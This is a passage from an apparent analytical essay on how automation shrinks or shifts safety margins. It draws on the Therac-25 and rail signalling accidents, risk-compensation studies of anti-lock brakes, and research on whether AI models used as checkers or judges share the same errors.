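AECL's first remedy after Tyler was to have hospitals remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that AECL's letter did not mention the danger. The final plan, in July 1987, included these pieces of hardware:

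- a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse that is too strong, whatever the software does
- a sensor that shows the operator the exact position of the turntable
- interlocks that block the beam if the turntable is in the wrong place, or if the target and filter are missing in X-ray mode
- a foot switch that the operator must hold down while certain parts of the machine move

The sensor and the circuit protect against different failures. A position sensor would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, because the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was where the operator wanted it but the beam settings were wrong. The pulse circuit responds to the radiation itself, so it can stop an overdose from either fault, or from one that nobody has found. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler,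 which included this circuit, would have prevented the Yakima overdose if they had already been in place.

Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophes. This uncertainty is a reasonable basis for a margin against unmodelled failures, though the margin covers only the harm that the hardware measures. Users also complained that the machine sometimes gave 10 to 30% too little radiation, which a circuit that detects strong pulses would not prevent.

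### Moving-block signalling and the Joo Koon collision

Railways traditionally keep trains apart by dividing the track into fixed blocks and allowing only one train in each. On Singapore's East-West Line, the blocks were about 200 metres long. A train's wheels complete an electrical circuit between the rails, so the signals protect even a train whose radio has failed. But the system detects only which block a train is in, so the next train has to stay out of the whole block. At 60 km/h, a train takes 12 seconds to cover 200 metres.

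With moving-block signalling, each train reports its position and speed by radio, and a computer keeps a protective zone around it as it moves. Trains can run closer together because the computer has a more exact position for each one. The extra distance previously left between trains allowed for uncertainty about where they were and had little to do with drivers' errors. If a train stops reporting, the software has to put a substitute zone around it.

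On 15 November 2017, a train lost both kinds of zone. Land Transport Guru's *CBTC Implementation Part 2*, an account by railway enthusiasts that draws on the findings of Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA), gives the sequence:

1. The train left its depot at 5:38 a.m. A fault in its onboard equipment cut it off from the new signalling, and the software put a substitute zone around it.
2. The train crossed a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. Engineers had not fully adapted these points to the new system, which registered them as permanently moving. The software could not handle this, and the substitute zone did not follow the train across.
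3. The train ran to the eastern end of the line and back. The old fixed-block signalling controlled this section and protected the train.
4. At Pioneer station, the train switched to the new signalling. The driver saw that something was wrong and reported it, and the control centre decided to take the train out of service at the next stop, Joo Koon.
5. At 8:18 the train reached Joo Koon, where the driver opened the platform doors by hand. This closed the track there to other trains, and a second train stopped 36 metres away.
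6. At 8:20 the driver closed the doors so that the empty train could leave, which reopened the track. The second train moved off automatically and hit the first about ten seconds later, at around 16 km/h.

The Straits Times (2017) reported 517 passengers on the second train. The collision injured 38 people, most of whom had bruises.

On the first day, officials gave a somewhat different explanation. They said the loss of protection had made the new system register the six-car train as a three-car train, so the second train miscalculated the distance (Malay Mail, 2017). Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon train collision* links the three-car reading to the original fault in the onboard equipment. The later findings attribute the collision to the missing zones.

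Officials also estimated at first that the trains were 10.6 metres apart, but train logs later showed that the gap was 36 metres. The timing supports the larger figure. If a train accelerates at 1 m/s² to 16 km/h and holds that speed, it covers 36 metres in about ten seconds and 10.6 metres in less than five.

Like the crews whose aircraft collided over Brazil in 2006, the second driver had no warning that a protective system had failed. Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, said that neither drivers nor controllers knew that a train could lose its protective zone. They had been taught that at least one zone would always remain. If the train accelerated as assumed earlier and braked at the same rate, the driver had about eight seconds to press the emergency stop. That is enough time for someone who expects trouble, but a train pulling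 into a station looks normal at first.

The day before, Thales, which supplied the new signalling, had connected the part that controlled trains on the western extension to the part still only being tested in the background elsewhere, which removed another safeguard. If the two had stayed separate, a new protective zone would have formed around the faulty train when it reached the extension, but because they were connected, the error carried over to the extension.

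The same train, with the same fault, had run safely under the old signalling for about two hours. This suggests that the fixed blocks provided protection that the new system lacked that morning. It doesn't show that moving-block signalling is generally more dangerous, because the failure arose from running the old and new systems together on the same line. Thales found in tests that the software would have handled the points correctly if the new system had been in full control. Thales was testing its own product, but LTA and the train operator, SMRT, also took part in re-enactments on the track.

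*Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2019) states that 86 metros in 40 countries used versions of the system. But each version is custom-built, so a good record elsewhere is limited evidence about any one line.

Thales modified the points the next day and agreed to change the software so that the zone would follow a train across points in any state. It also set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore. On the evening of the accident, SMRT ran fewer trains on another line with the new signalling, to leave larger gaps between them. LTA then kept the two parts of the East-West Line separate until the whole line could use the new system. This stopped trains from crossing between the old and new signalling, but passengers had to take buses across the break for about six months.

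### A backup computer in Hong Kong

In March 2019, two trains collided near Hong Kong's Central station during a night-time drill with new moving-block signalling. The operator, MTR, had isolated the line's existing fixed-block system for the drill. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from the government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, traces the collision to a backup computer.

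Three computers could control that part of the line. The second ran in step with the first and could replace it at once. MTR had asked for a third so that trains could keep running if both failed. All three had the same hardware and software, according to *18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report* (Tang, 2019), a blog post that summarises the findings of MTR's own panel. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, chose not to copy six kinds of data to the third computer, to keep bad data in the first two from disabling it. The third computer was supposed to rebuild that data when it took over.

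One of the six described conflict zones, such as crossovers, where only one train may enter at a time. After a programming error in July 2017, the third computer no longer rebuilt this information. During the drill, staff simulated a failure of the first two computers, and the third took over without the conflict zone data for Central. It therefore allowed two trains into the crossover. One train, travelling at 19 km/h, hit the other, travelling at 31 km/h. The driver of the first train had pressed the emergency stop too late.

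The first two computers were out of action because the drill required it, and only the third lacked the data, so this was not a common-cause failure, even though the computers had the same software. A precaution against common-cause failure had introduced a new fault. The contractor could have had a separate team write the third computer's program, but experiments have found that independently written programs can share faults too.

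The third computer was there to keep the service running, but a railway can usually stop its trains safely instead. Tang lists as a separate error that the software let the third computer take control while its conflict protection was missing. If the software had prevented this, the drill would probably have ended in a delay.

The investigators disagreed about how easily testing could have found the error. EMSD thought that fuller simulations might have revealed it. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert whom EMSD consulted, cautioned that nobody can test complex software for every situation, and that simulations depend on what their designers imagine. Smith is right in general, but his point is less persuasive here because the third computer's whole purpose was to take over from the other two, and keeping two trains out of a crossover is a basic function of signalling. After the accident,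 EMSD reproduced the collision in simulators with the same software. The contractor had not run that test because the need to rebuild the conflict data was missing from its design documents.

An independent safety assessor had warned MTR from October 2018 that weaknesses in the software's development could lead to unsafe incidents. MTR postponed opening the new system but continued the drills. EMSD criticised the report by MTR's panel for focusing on the contractor's failings and omitting MTR's supervision of the project. An organisation that investigates its own accident may correctly identify the faulty code but still give an incomplete account of why nobody found it before the accident.

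### From causes to rates

Investigators can be fairly sure how a failure happened if they can reproduce it, as Hager did in Tyler and EMSD did in its simulators, but they can say much less about how often such failures occur. Leveson and Turner don't say how many patients were treated with the Therac-25. The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 in the two years before its first overdose. If all eleven machines had been that busy for three years, they would have treated about 8,000 people, and six overdoses would mean about one for every 1,400 patients.

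The number of overdoses is also uncertain. US government auditors found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. Overdoses as severe as those in the table are harder to miss, but staff in Marietta and Yakima did not at first recognise what had happened.

Judging automation by accident reports alone would make it look more dangerous than it is, because the reports don't measure its benefits. The Therac-25's higher energy spared more of the healthy tissue above a deep tumour, but Leveson and Turner do not estimate how many patients benefited. Even an exact accident rate would therefore not show whether patients were worse off than with an older machine. The reports on the train collisions don't count the collisions that automatic signalling prevented.

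Accident reports can also make a system look safer than it is, because they leave out failures that another safeguard kept from causing an accident. In *LTA’s explanation raises more questions than answers*, Giam asked how many times trains in Singapore had lost their protective zone without anyone noticing. It was a good question, although Giam is an opposition politician with a reason to press the government. The new system's logs should have contained the answer. If the zone had often disappeared while the old signalling was in control, the collision was much less of a freak event than it seemed.

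The tripped breakers in Chicago were a similar record. Tracing them to their cause before 1986 might have revealed the Tyler fault before it injured anyone. Before removing a safeguard, a company can record how often it acts and investigate the cause each time. This works poorly for a safeguard that seldom acts.

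## Field studies of how people and organisations use up safety gains

AECL decided to leave protective circuits out of the Therac-25. A margin can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it, for example when drivers with better brakes follow the car in front more closely, or when a manager schedules more work because a new machine has made the work easier. Researchers have studied this mostly with conventional technology such as anti-lock brakes. They have found that people sometimes use up all of a safety gain, often part of it, and sometimes none.

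### The law of stretched systems

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, describes a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people run every system at its capacity and use any improvement to work faster or more intensively. Woods credits the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and Lawrence Hirschhorn, among others, with noticing the pattern. According to a review of the Gulf War that Woods cites as an example, designers meant much of the new military equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used almost every improvement to demand more of its operators.

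In *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) applies the law to air traffic control. European planners wanted to triple capacity by 2020, make flying ten times as safe and halve costs. If "ten times as safe" means a tenth of the risk per flight, tripling the number of flights would cut total accidents by 70% rather than 90%. In these written goals, the planners chose to use part of the safety gain to allow more flights.

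Hollnagel's other example involves no such plan. A standard radio clearance to an arriving aircraft takes 4.7 seconds to say. A German controller's version took 3.0 seconds because it left out the words "identified", "cleared" and "approved", even with a local greeting added. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions for each, controllers speak about 700 times an hour. At 4.7 seconds each, these transmissions would fill 55 minutes of the hour, compared with 35 minutes at 3.0 seconds each, not counting the time pilots take to read instructions back. Standard wording is a margin against misunderstanding, but traffic this heavy leaves controllers hardly any time for it.

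The law summarises case studies and does not specify how much of a gain people use up, or how quickly. It is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can always reply that a system with spare capacity has not been stretched yet. Starlink fits the law only partly. Automation let SpaceX fly more than 10,000 satellites, but it also let the company move satellites out of the way at a much lower collision risk than the industry standard.

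Woods's more useful warning concerns what he calls the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can replace a person while everything else stays the same. The earlier autopilot calculation depends on this assumption, because it compares a pilot and a machine at several margins but leaves traffic, schedules and staffing unchanged.

### Rasmussen's model

In 1997 Rasmussen published a model of how work can become dangerous without anyone intending it. The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* explains that he compared people's work to a gas particle moving at random inside three boundaries. The company goes broke if work crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers ask for more efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Together these pressures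 move work towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is.

Suppose a team keeps ten minutes in reserve for a machine failure and trims the reserve by 5% every month that nothing goes wrong. After 14 months, less than five minutes remain. If failures that need more than five minutes happen once every five years on average, there is a 79% chance that the team has not yet had one, and each month without trouble looks like evidence that the last cut was safe.

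Better automation may move the accident boundary farther away, but it also makes near misses rarer, and people use near misses to judge where the boundary is. Rasmussen's model doesn't predict how fast work will drift towards the boundary, and inspections or laws can counter the drift. Researchers have to measure people's behaviour to find out how much of a safety gain they use up.

### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

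Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car stays steerable and usually stops sooner. Before ABS was common, a German researcher estimated from accident records that fitting it to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. This assumed that drivers would not change how they drove. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, adjusts such estimates with a feedback factor, f:

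actual gain = (1 + f) × expected gain

If drivers don't change their behaviour, f is 0 and the whole safety gain remains. If f is −0.5, an expected reduction of 12% becomes 6%. At −1 the gain disappears, and below −1 the measure makes safety worse.

In the strongest test, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, according to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. Random assignment was important because riskier drivers may choose to buy cars with ABS, which could explain why German insurers had found higher crash rates in those cars.

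The taxis with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. Evans reports no overall change, while Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports "rather more" accidents with ABS. Neither reports the predicted reduction. Some drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and they seemed to be less careful on snow and ice than the brakes justified. But the extra crashes were less severe than those the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that ABS probably still reduced harm, though by less than expected.

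Norwegian researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead significantly more closely, which *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites as a sign of adaptation. They did not drive faster, but dense traffic may have prevented that. The taxis were not assigned at random, so the Oslo study is weaker evidence than the Munich study about what caused the difference, but it is better evidence about the safety margin because it measured following distance directly.

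Evans and a colleague had already estimated what share of an added time margin drivers use up. On private roads, they asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. In some trials, the experimenters restricted the drivers' acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three-quarters of the gain, which makes f about −0.74.

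### Evidence that drivers do not always compensate

US researchers looked for the same effect on ordinary roads and did not find it. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured cars' speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways. They filmed 9,968 licence plates and traced as many as they could to find out which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers do not adapt to ABS in real-world driving. That conclusion is too broad, because speed on a divided highway in daylight is weak evidence of how closely drivers follow other cars or how fast they take a slippery bend.

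The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, also ran a more detailed study of everyday driving that measured headway, among other things. NHTSA reports that drivers with ABS did not drive faster, accelerate harder or press the brake pedal harder than other drivers.

The crash figures may also have been disappointing because many drivers did not know how to use the brakes. In a telephone survey described by Mazzae and colleagues, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS, and drivers can hardly rely on a system they do not know they have. In a track test with a sudden obstacle on a dry road, 69% of drivers did not brake hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that women with ABS reported more accidents than women without it, but the difference largely disappeared among those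 who knew most about the system. If overconfidence were the main cause, the best-informed drivers would probably have had the largest excess of accidents.

Later crash data were more favourable too. A US analysis in 2000 found that ABS seemed to prevent most types of crash except side impacts, although fatal rollovers of light trucks increased.

Across road safety as a whole, compensation varies enormously. The table combines several of the cases that Evans reviewed.

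| Change | How people responded | How much of the expected gain remained |
|---|---|---|
| Protective beams inside car doors | Most drivers did not know about them | Practically all |
| Seat-belt laws | No clear change in driving | About 90–120% |
| Studded tyres | Drove faster round a bend | Part |
| Stronger acceleration | Accepted shorter gaps | About a quarter |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Probably felt safer than they were | None; about twice as many people hit, relative to use |

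Seat belts are a good test because opponents confidently predicted compensation. In Britain, John Adams warned that belted drivers would endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament required studies alongside the new law. According to Pfafferott, they showed after two years that this had not happened.

According to Pfafferott, an OECD expert group also concluded that people are most likely to adapt when they notice a measure's effect immediately, when it lets them do something they could not do before, and when it makes them feel safer. By these criteria, managers are likely to adapt to workplace automation, since they see the saved minutes and idle staff every day. But the measurements come from individual drivers. Most of the evidence on organisations is weaker, consisting of case studies like the Gulf War review.

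Newer driver aids may affect only some people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) compared speeding tickets across 6,318 car models in Israel, covering 2.6 million cars. Its estimates imply roughly 11 to 14% more tickets for models with warnings about lane departure, following distance or pedestrians. Once the researchers accounted for parking tickets, the link remained only among models whose drivers often broke the rules. Such data cannot show whether the warnings encouraged speeding or fast drivers bought cars with them.

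A large safety gain may remain even if people compensate. Vertlib and colleagues cite a simulation study in which some driver aids were almost 50% less effective than earlier estimates of their ideal performance. By that study's estimate, such aids could still prevent 13 to 30% of crashes.

### The time a human backup needs

Automation can leave people less time to respond in an emergency and also make them need more, as the National Research Council warned about air traffic control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why they need more time. Someone who takes over from a failed machine needs recent practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, and people who only monitor a machine lose both.

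Experienced operators can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a machine do the work, a formerly skilled operator may perform like a beginner. That makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did in normal operation.

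Even a skilled operator needs time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over immediately has very little information to act on. The automation may also have hidden the fault by correcting for it. For example, a controller can keep a leaking tank full by pumping harder, and the operator may notice nothing until the pump reaches its limit.

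The following invented figures show how the two effects combine. The margin is the time available minus the time needed.

| | Time available | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Faster operation, operator in practice | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Same pace, operator out of practice | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Faster operation, operator out of practice | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | −2 minutes |

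Either change alone leaves some margin, so a production manager could approve the faster pace and a training manager could cut practice sessions, each with a calculation that looks sound. Together, the two changes would leave the operator no chance of recovering in time.

Bainbridge argues that the right remedy depends on how fast a failure develops. If people have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the process down by hand. If they have only seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if none is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds in between, well-practised emergency actions can give people more time. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody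 knows about, so operators also need to learn general strategies for diagnosing problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least experience of taking over.

Earlier studies support this argument, but it does not measure how much longer recovery takes after automation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses a more recent example of the dangers of taking over without preparation, the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and before the first crash it had not told them that the software existed, so the pilots in that crash could not have practised taking over from it.

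### Telling a decision from unnoticed erosion

When people deliberately reduce a safety margin, they leave a record of the old margin, what it protected against, and the evidence that a smaller one is enough. ICAO set a target level of safety before it halved the vertical spacing between aircraft, and monitors measured how accurately the fleet kept to its altitudes. Companies that wanted truck platooning had to ask legislators for exemptions. The written rule usually stays the same when a margin erodes, as when controllers shorten their phrases or the same few reviewers approve a growing volume of AI-written code.

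The written rule can therefore be a poor baseline for assessing automation. The truck drivers whom Nodine and colleagues recorded stayed about two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, although their handbooks recommended five to seven. A company that programmed its trucks to keep a four-second gap would roughly double the gap those drivers kept, even though it would be shorter than the handbooks recommended.

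To detect whether people use up a safety gain, researchers have to measure what people do before and after the machine arrives. The OECD group recommended stating in advance how people might adapt, then comparing those who get the new equipment with a group that does not. Pfafferott describes plans for such a study in eastern Germany, where researchers would make slippery roads less slippery and record whether drivers sped up. Issues in Science and Technology recommends testing new devices first in simulators and then on the road, long enough for drivers to get used to them.

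Early tests can reveal problems that engineers would not expect. In one simulator study, the accelerator pedal stiffened when a collision was less than four seconds away, and drivers spent less time at headways below one second. A later version also stiffened the pedal whenever the headway fell below one second. With this version, drivers spent more time at those headways and drove faster, perhaps because they found two criteria harder to understand.

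Measuring the margin gives an answer much sooner than counting accidents. The Munich researchers needed accident records from three years, whereas the Oslo researchers found shorter headways by filming 213 taxis. A company that plans to keep half of a safety gain can also measure the margin to check whether its staff have already used more than half of the gain.

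## Experiments on whether machine checkers fail together

A second check helps only with errors that the first one missed, and how many of those it catches can differ greatly from how many errors it catches overall. This difference matters more now that companies use AI to review AI-written code, because two AI models may overlook the same things.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose an AI misses 5% of defects, and a human who checks afterwards misses 10% of the defects the AI missed. Together they miss 10% of 5%, or 0.5% of all defects. If the human's errors are independent of the AI's, the human would also miss 10% of all defects when working alone.

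If a second AI replaces the human and misses only 5% of all defects, like the first, it is a better checker than the human. But the two AIs find similar defects difficult, so the second misses 40% of those that the first missed. Together they miss 40% of 5%, or 2%. Out of 10,000 defects, the two AIs miss 200, while the AI and the human miss 50.

Researchers often express this dependence as a correlation, r. It is 0 if two checkers' errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. When both checkers have the same miss rate, m, the second one misses this share of the defects that got past the first:

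m + r(1 − m)

For two checkers that each miss 5% of defects:

| Correlation of errors | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 1.2% |
| 0.37 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.56 | 58% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 3.8% |

The second AI would match the human in the example only if its correlation with the first AI were about 0.05. Even when it falls short of the human, it is better than no second check, since it catches 60% of the defects the first AI missed. The human could also lose their advantage by relying on the first AI, which is a risk in MASAI too. If the human missed 40% of the defects the first AI missed, the second AI would be just as good.

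### Separately written programs

Separately written programs are best at outvoting a faulty one when they fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests.

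Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two of these cases, eight programs failed.

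About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Students at different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes individual faults and leaves the shared ones. The programs were short and all did the same task, so the tenfold figure may not apply elsewhere.

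Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight programs, written in three programming languages with tools from several companies, passed the first 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

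The AI programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This doesn't mean they were more independent than the students' programs, because the ratio depends heavily on how reliable the individual programs are. Among the 13 AI programs written in Pascal, the language the students used, the ratio was 155.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single AI program to 131 for three programs voting together. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very faulty program, which any two sound programs could outvote.

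In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program must handle, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

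### Shared mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on about 14,000. When two models in the 71-model set both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the 349-model set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers seem plausible to anyone who half understands the question.

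Using models from different companies helped only a little. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Accuracy had a stronger effect than company in the smaller set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 percentage points more often. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and more accurate models again had more similar errors.

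Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure therefore compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

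(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, including models from other developers, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

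*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. It defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Although the models came from three companies, the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs.

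The method itself produces much of the correlation in these figures. Both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome, so they rise and fall together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened and two people forecast them by writing down random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Analysing the events that happened separately from those that did not would avoid this problem.

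The models might have read about some outcomes during training, so Spiro checked for leaked answers. Removing the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. Leaks therefore don't explain the result, but the problem with the outcome remains.

More recent models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To show how much this weakens a vote, the researchers calculated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information as n correlated ones:

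n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For these three models the result is 1.4. Five weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.20. Among leading models, using different developers did not lower the correlation, which was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

A leading model and a weaker open one had a correlation of only 0.07, so Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones. This raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the others, the mixed group won by 71% to 68%. A less accurate checker can therefore improve a group, but only if its independence outweighs its extra mistakes.

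Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together on a task before testing them on it. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text, as a computer shrinks a file. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. They adjusted for how often each character occurred, so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

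They then compared the models' errors on ten other tests, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was to the remaining models. This is a stricter standard than assuming they pick wrong answers at random. On all ten tests, models whose text had less in common made fewer of the same errors, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12). That is too weak to choose a reliable pair of checkers, and nobody has yet tested whether pairs chosen this way catch more errors.

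| Study | Do stronger models share more errors? | Do different developers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | A little |
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | Not reliably |
| Spiro | Not tested | Unclear because of the measure |
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Tieman and Markou | Not tested; adjusted for accuracy | Not tested |
| Nogueira and colleagues | No, their failures were more distinctive | Different models helped partly |

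The disagreement in the last row may come from differences between the tasks. In programming, stronger models avoid simple faults that weaker models share. On a multiple-choice test, the few questions that strong models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Two checkers may fail together simply because some cases are hard for any checker. The defect gets through whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy, since using a different model will not help much with a case that every model gets wrong.

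Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the open models' results to identify hard questions. The correlation among leading models stayed at 0.47 on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. This suggests the leading models share specific weaknesses, but the questions that are hard for weak models may differ from those that are hard for strong models.

Errors in the answer key could matter more. Suppose two models each make mistakes in 4% of cases, independently of each other, and the key is wrong in another 4%. When the key is wrong, both models usually give the right answer and are marked wrong. They would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, although their real errors are unrelated. As models become more accurate, the key accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors.

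Answer keys do contain such errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older tests reappear in newer ones that reuse the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question for which the key gives B but every model answered D. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of the answers in their key, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they did this with the weaker models, which were right only about 63% of the time and whose many real errors would have diluted the effect. The result is therefore little evidence about the 0.56 correlation for the leading models.

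Researchers can largely avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did so in astrophysics papers and compared which errors six AI reviewing systems found. Correlations between the systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so their findings overlapped, but they often caught different errors. Two systems that worked differently but had the same instructions correlated at 0.48. This is better evidence about second checks than a multiple-choice test, because the reviewers had to find defects in someone else's work.

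### Comparisons with human checkers

The students' programs showed that people share blind spots too. Language models learn from human writing, so they may inherit some of these. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' average errors across topics followed much the same pattern as the models' errors, but the comparison covered only five topics.

Few studies have compared people and AI directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. By the same formula as above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Across three sets of questions, the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8.

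The human figure is probably too favorable. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

Human reviewers of scientific papers also appear more independent than AI reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scores of two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 on 60 papers, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers. But these are overall scores, and nobody knows which were mistaken, so the correlations don't show whether reviewers make the same mistakes. Low correlation also doesn't make a reviewer useful as a second check, since scores assigned at random would be independent too.

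The most direct evidence comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic images of legal evidence. Pairs of AI models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. Correlations between people and individual models were lower, at 0.26 to 0.34.

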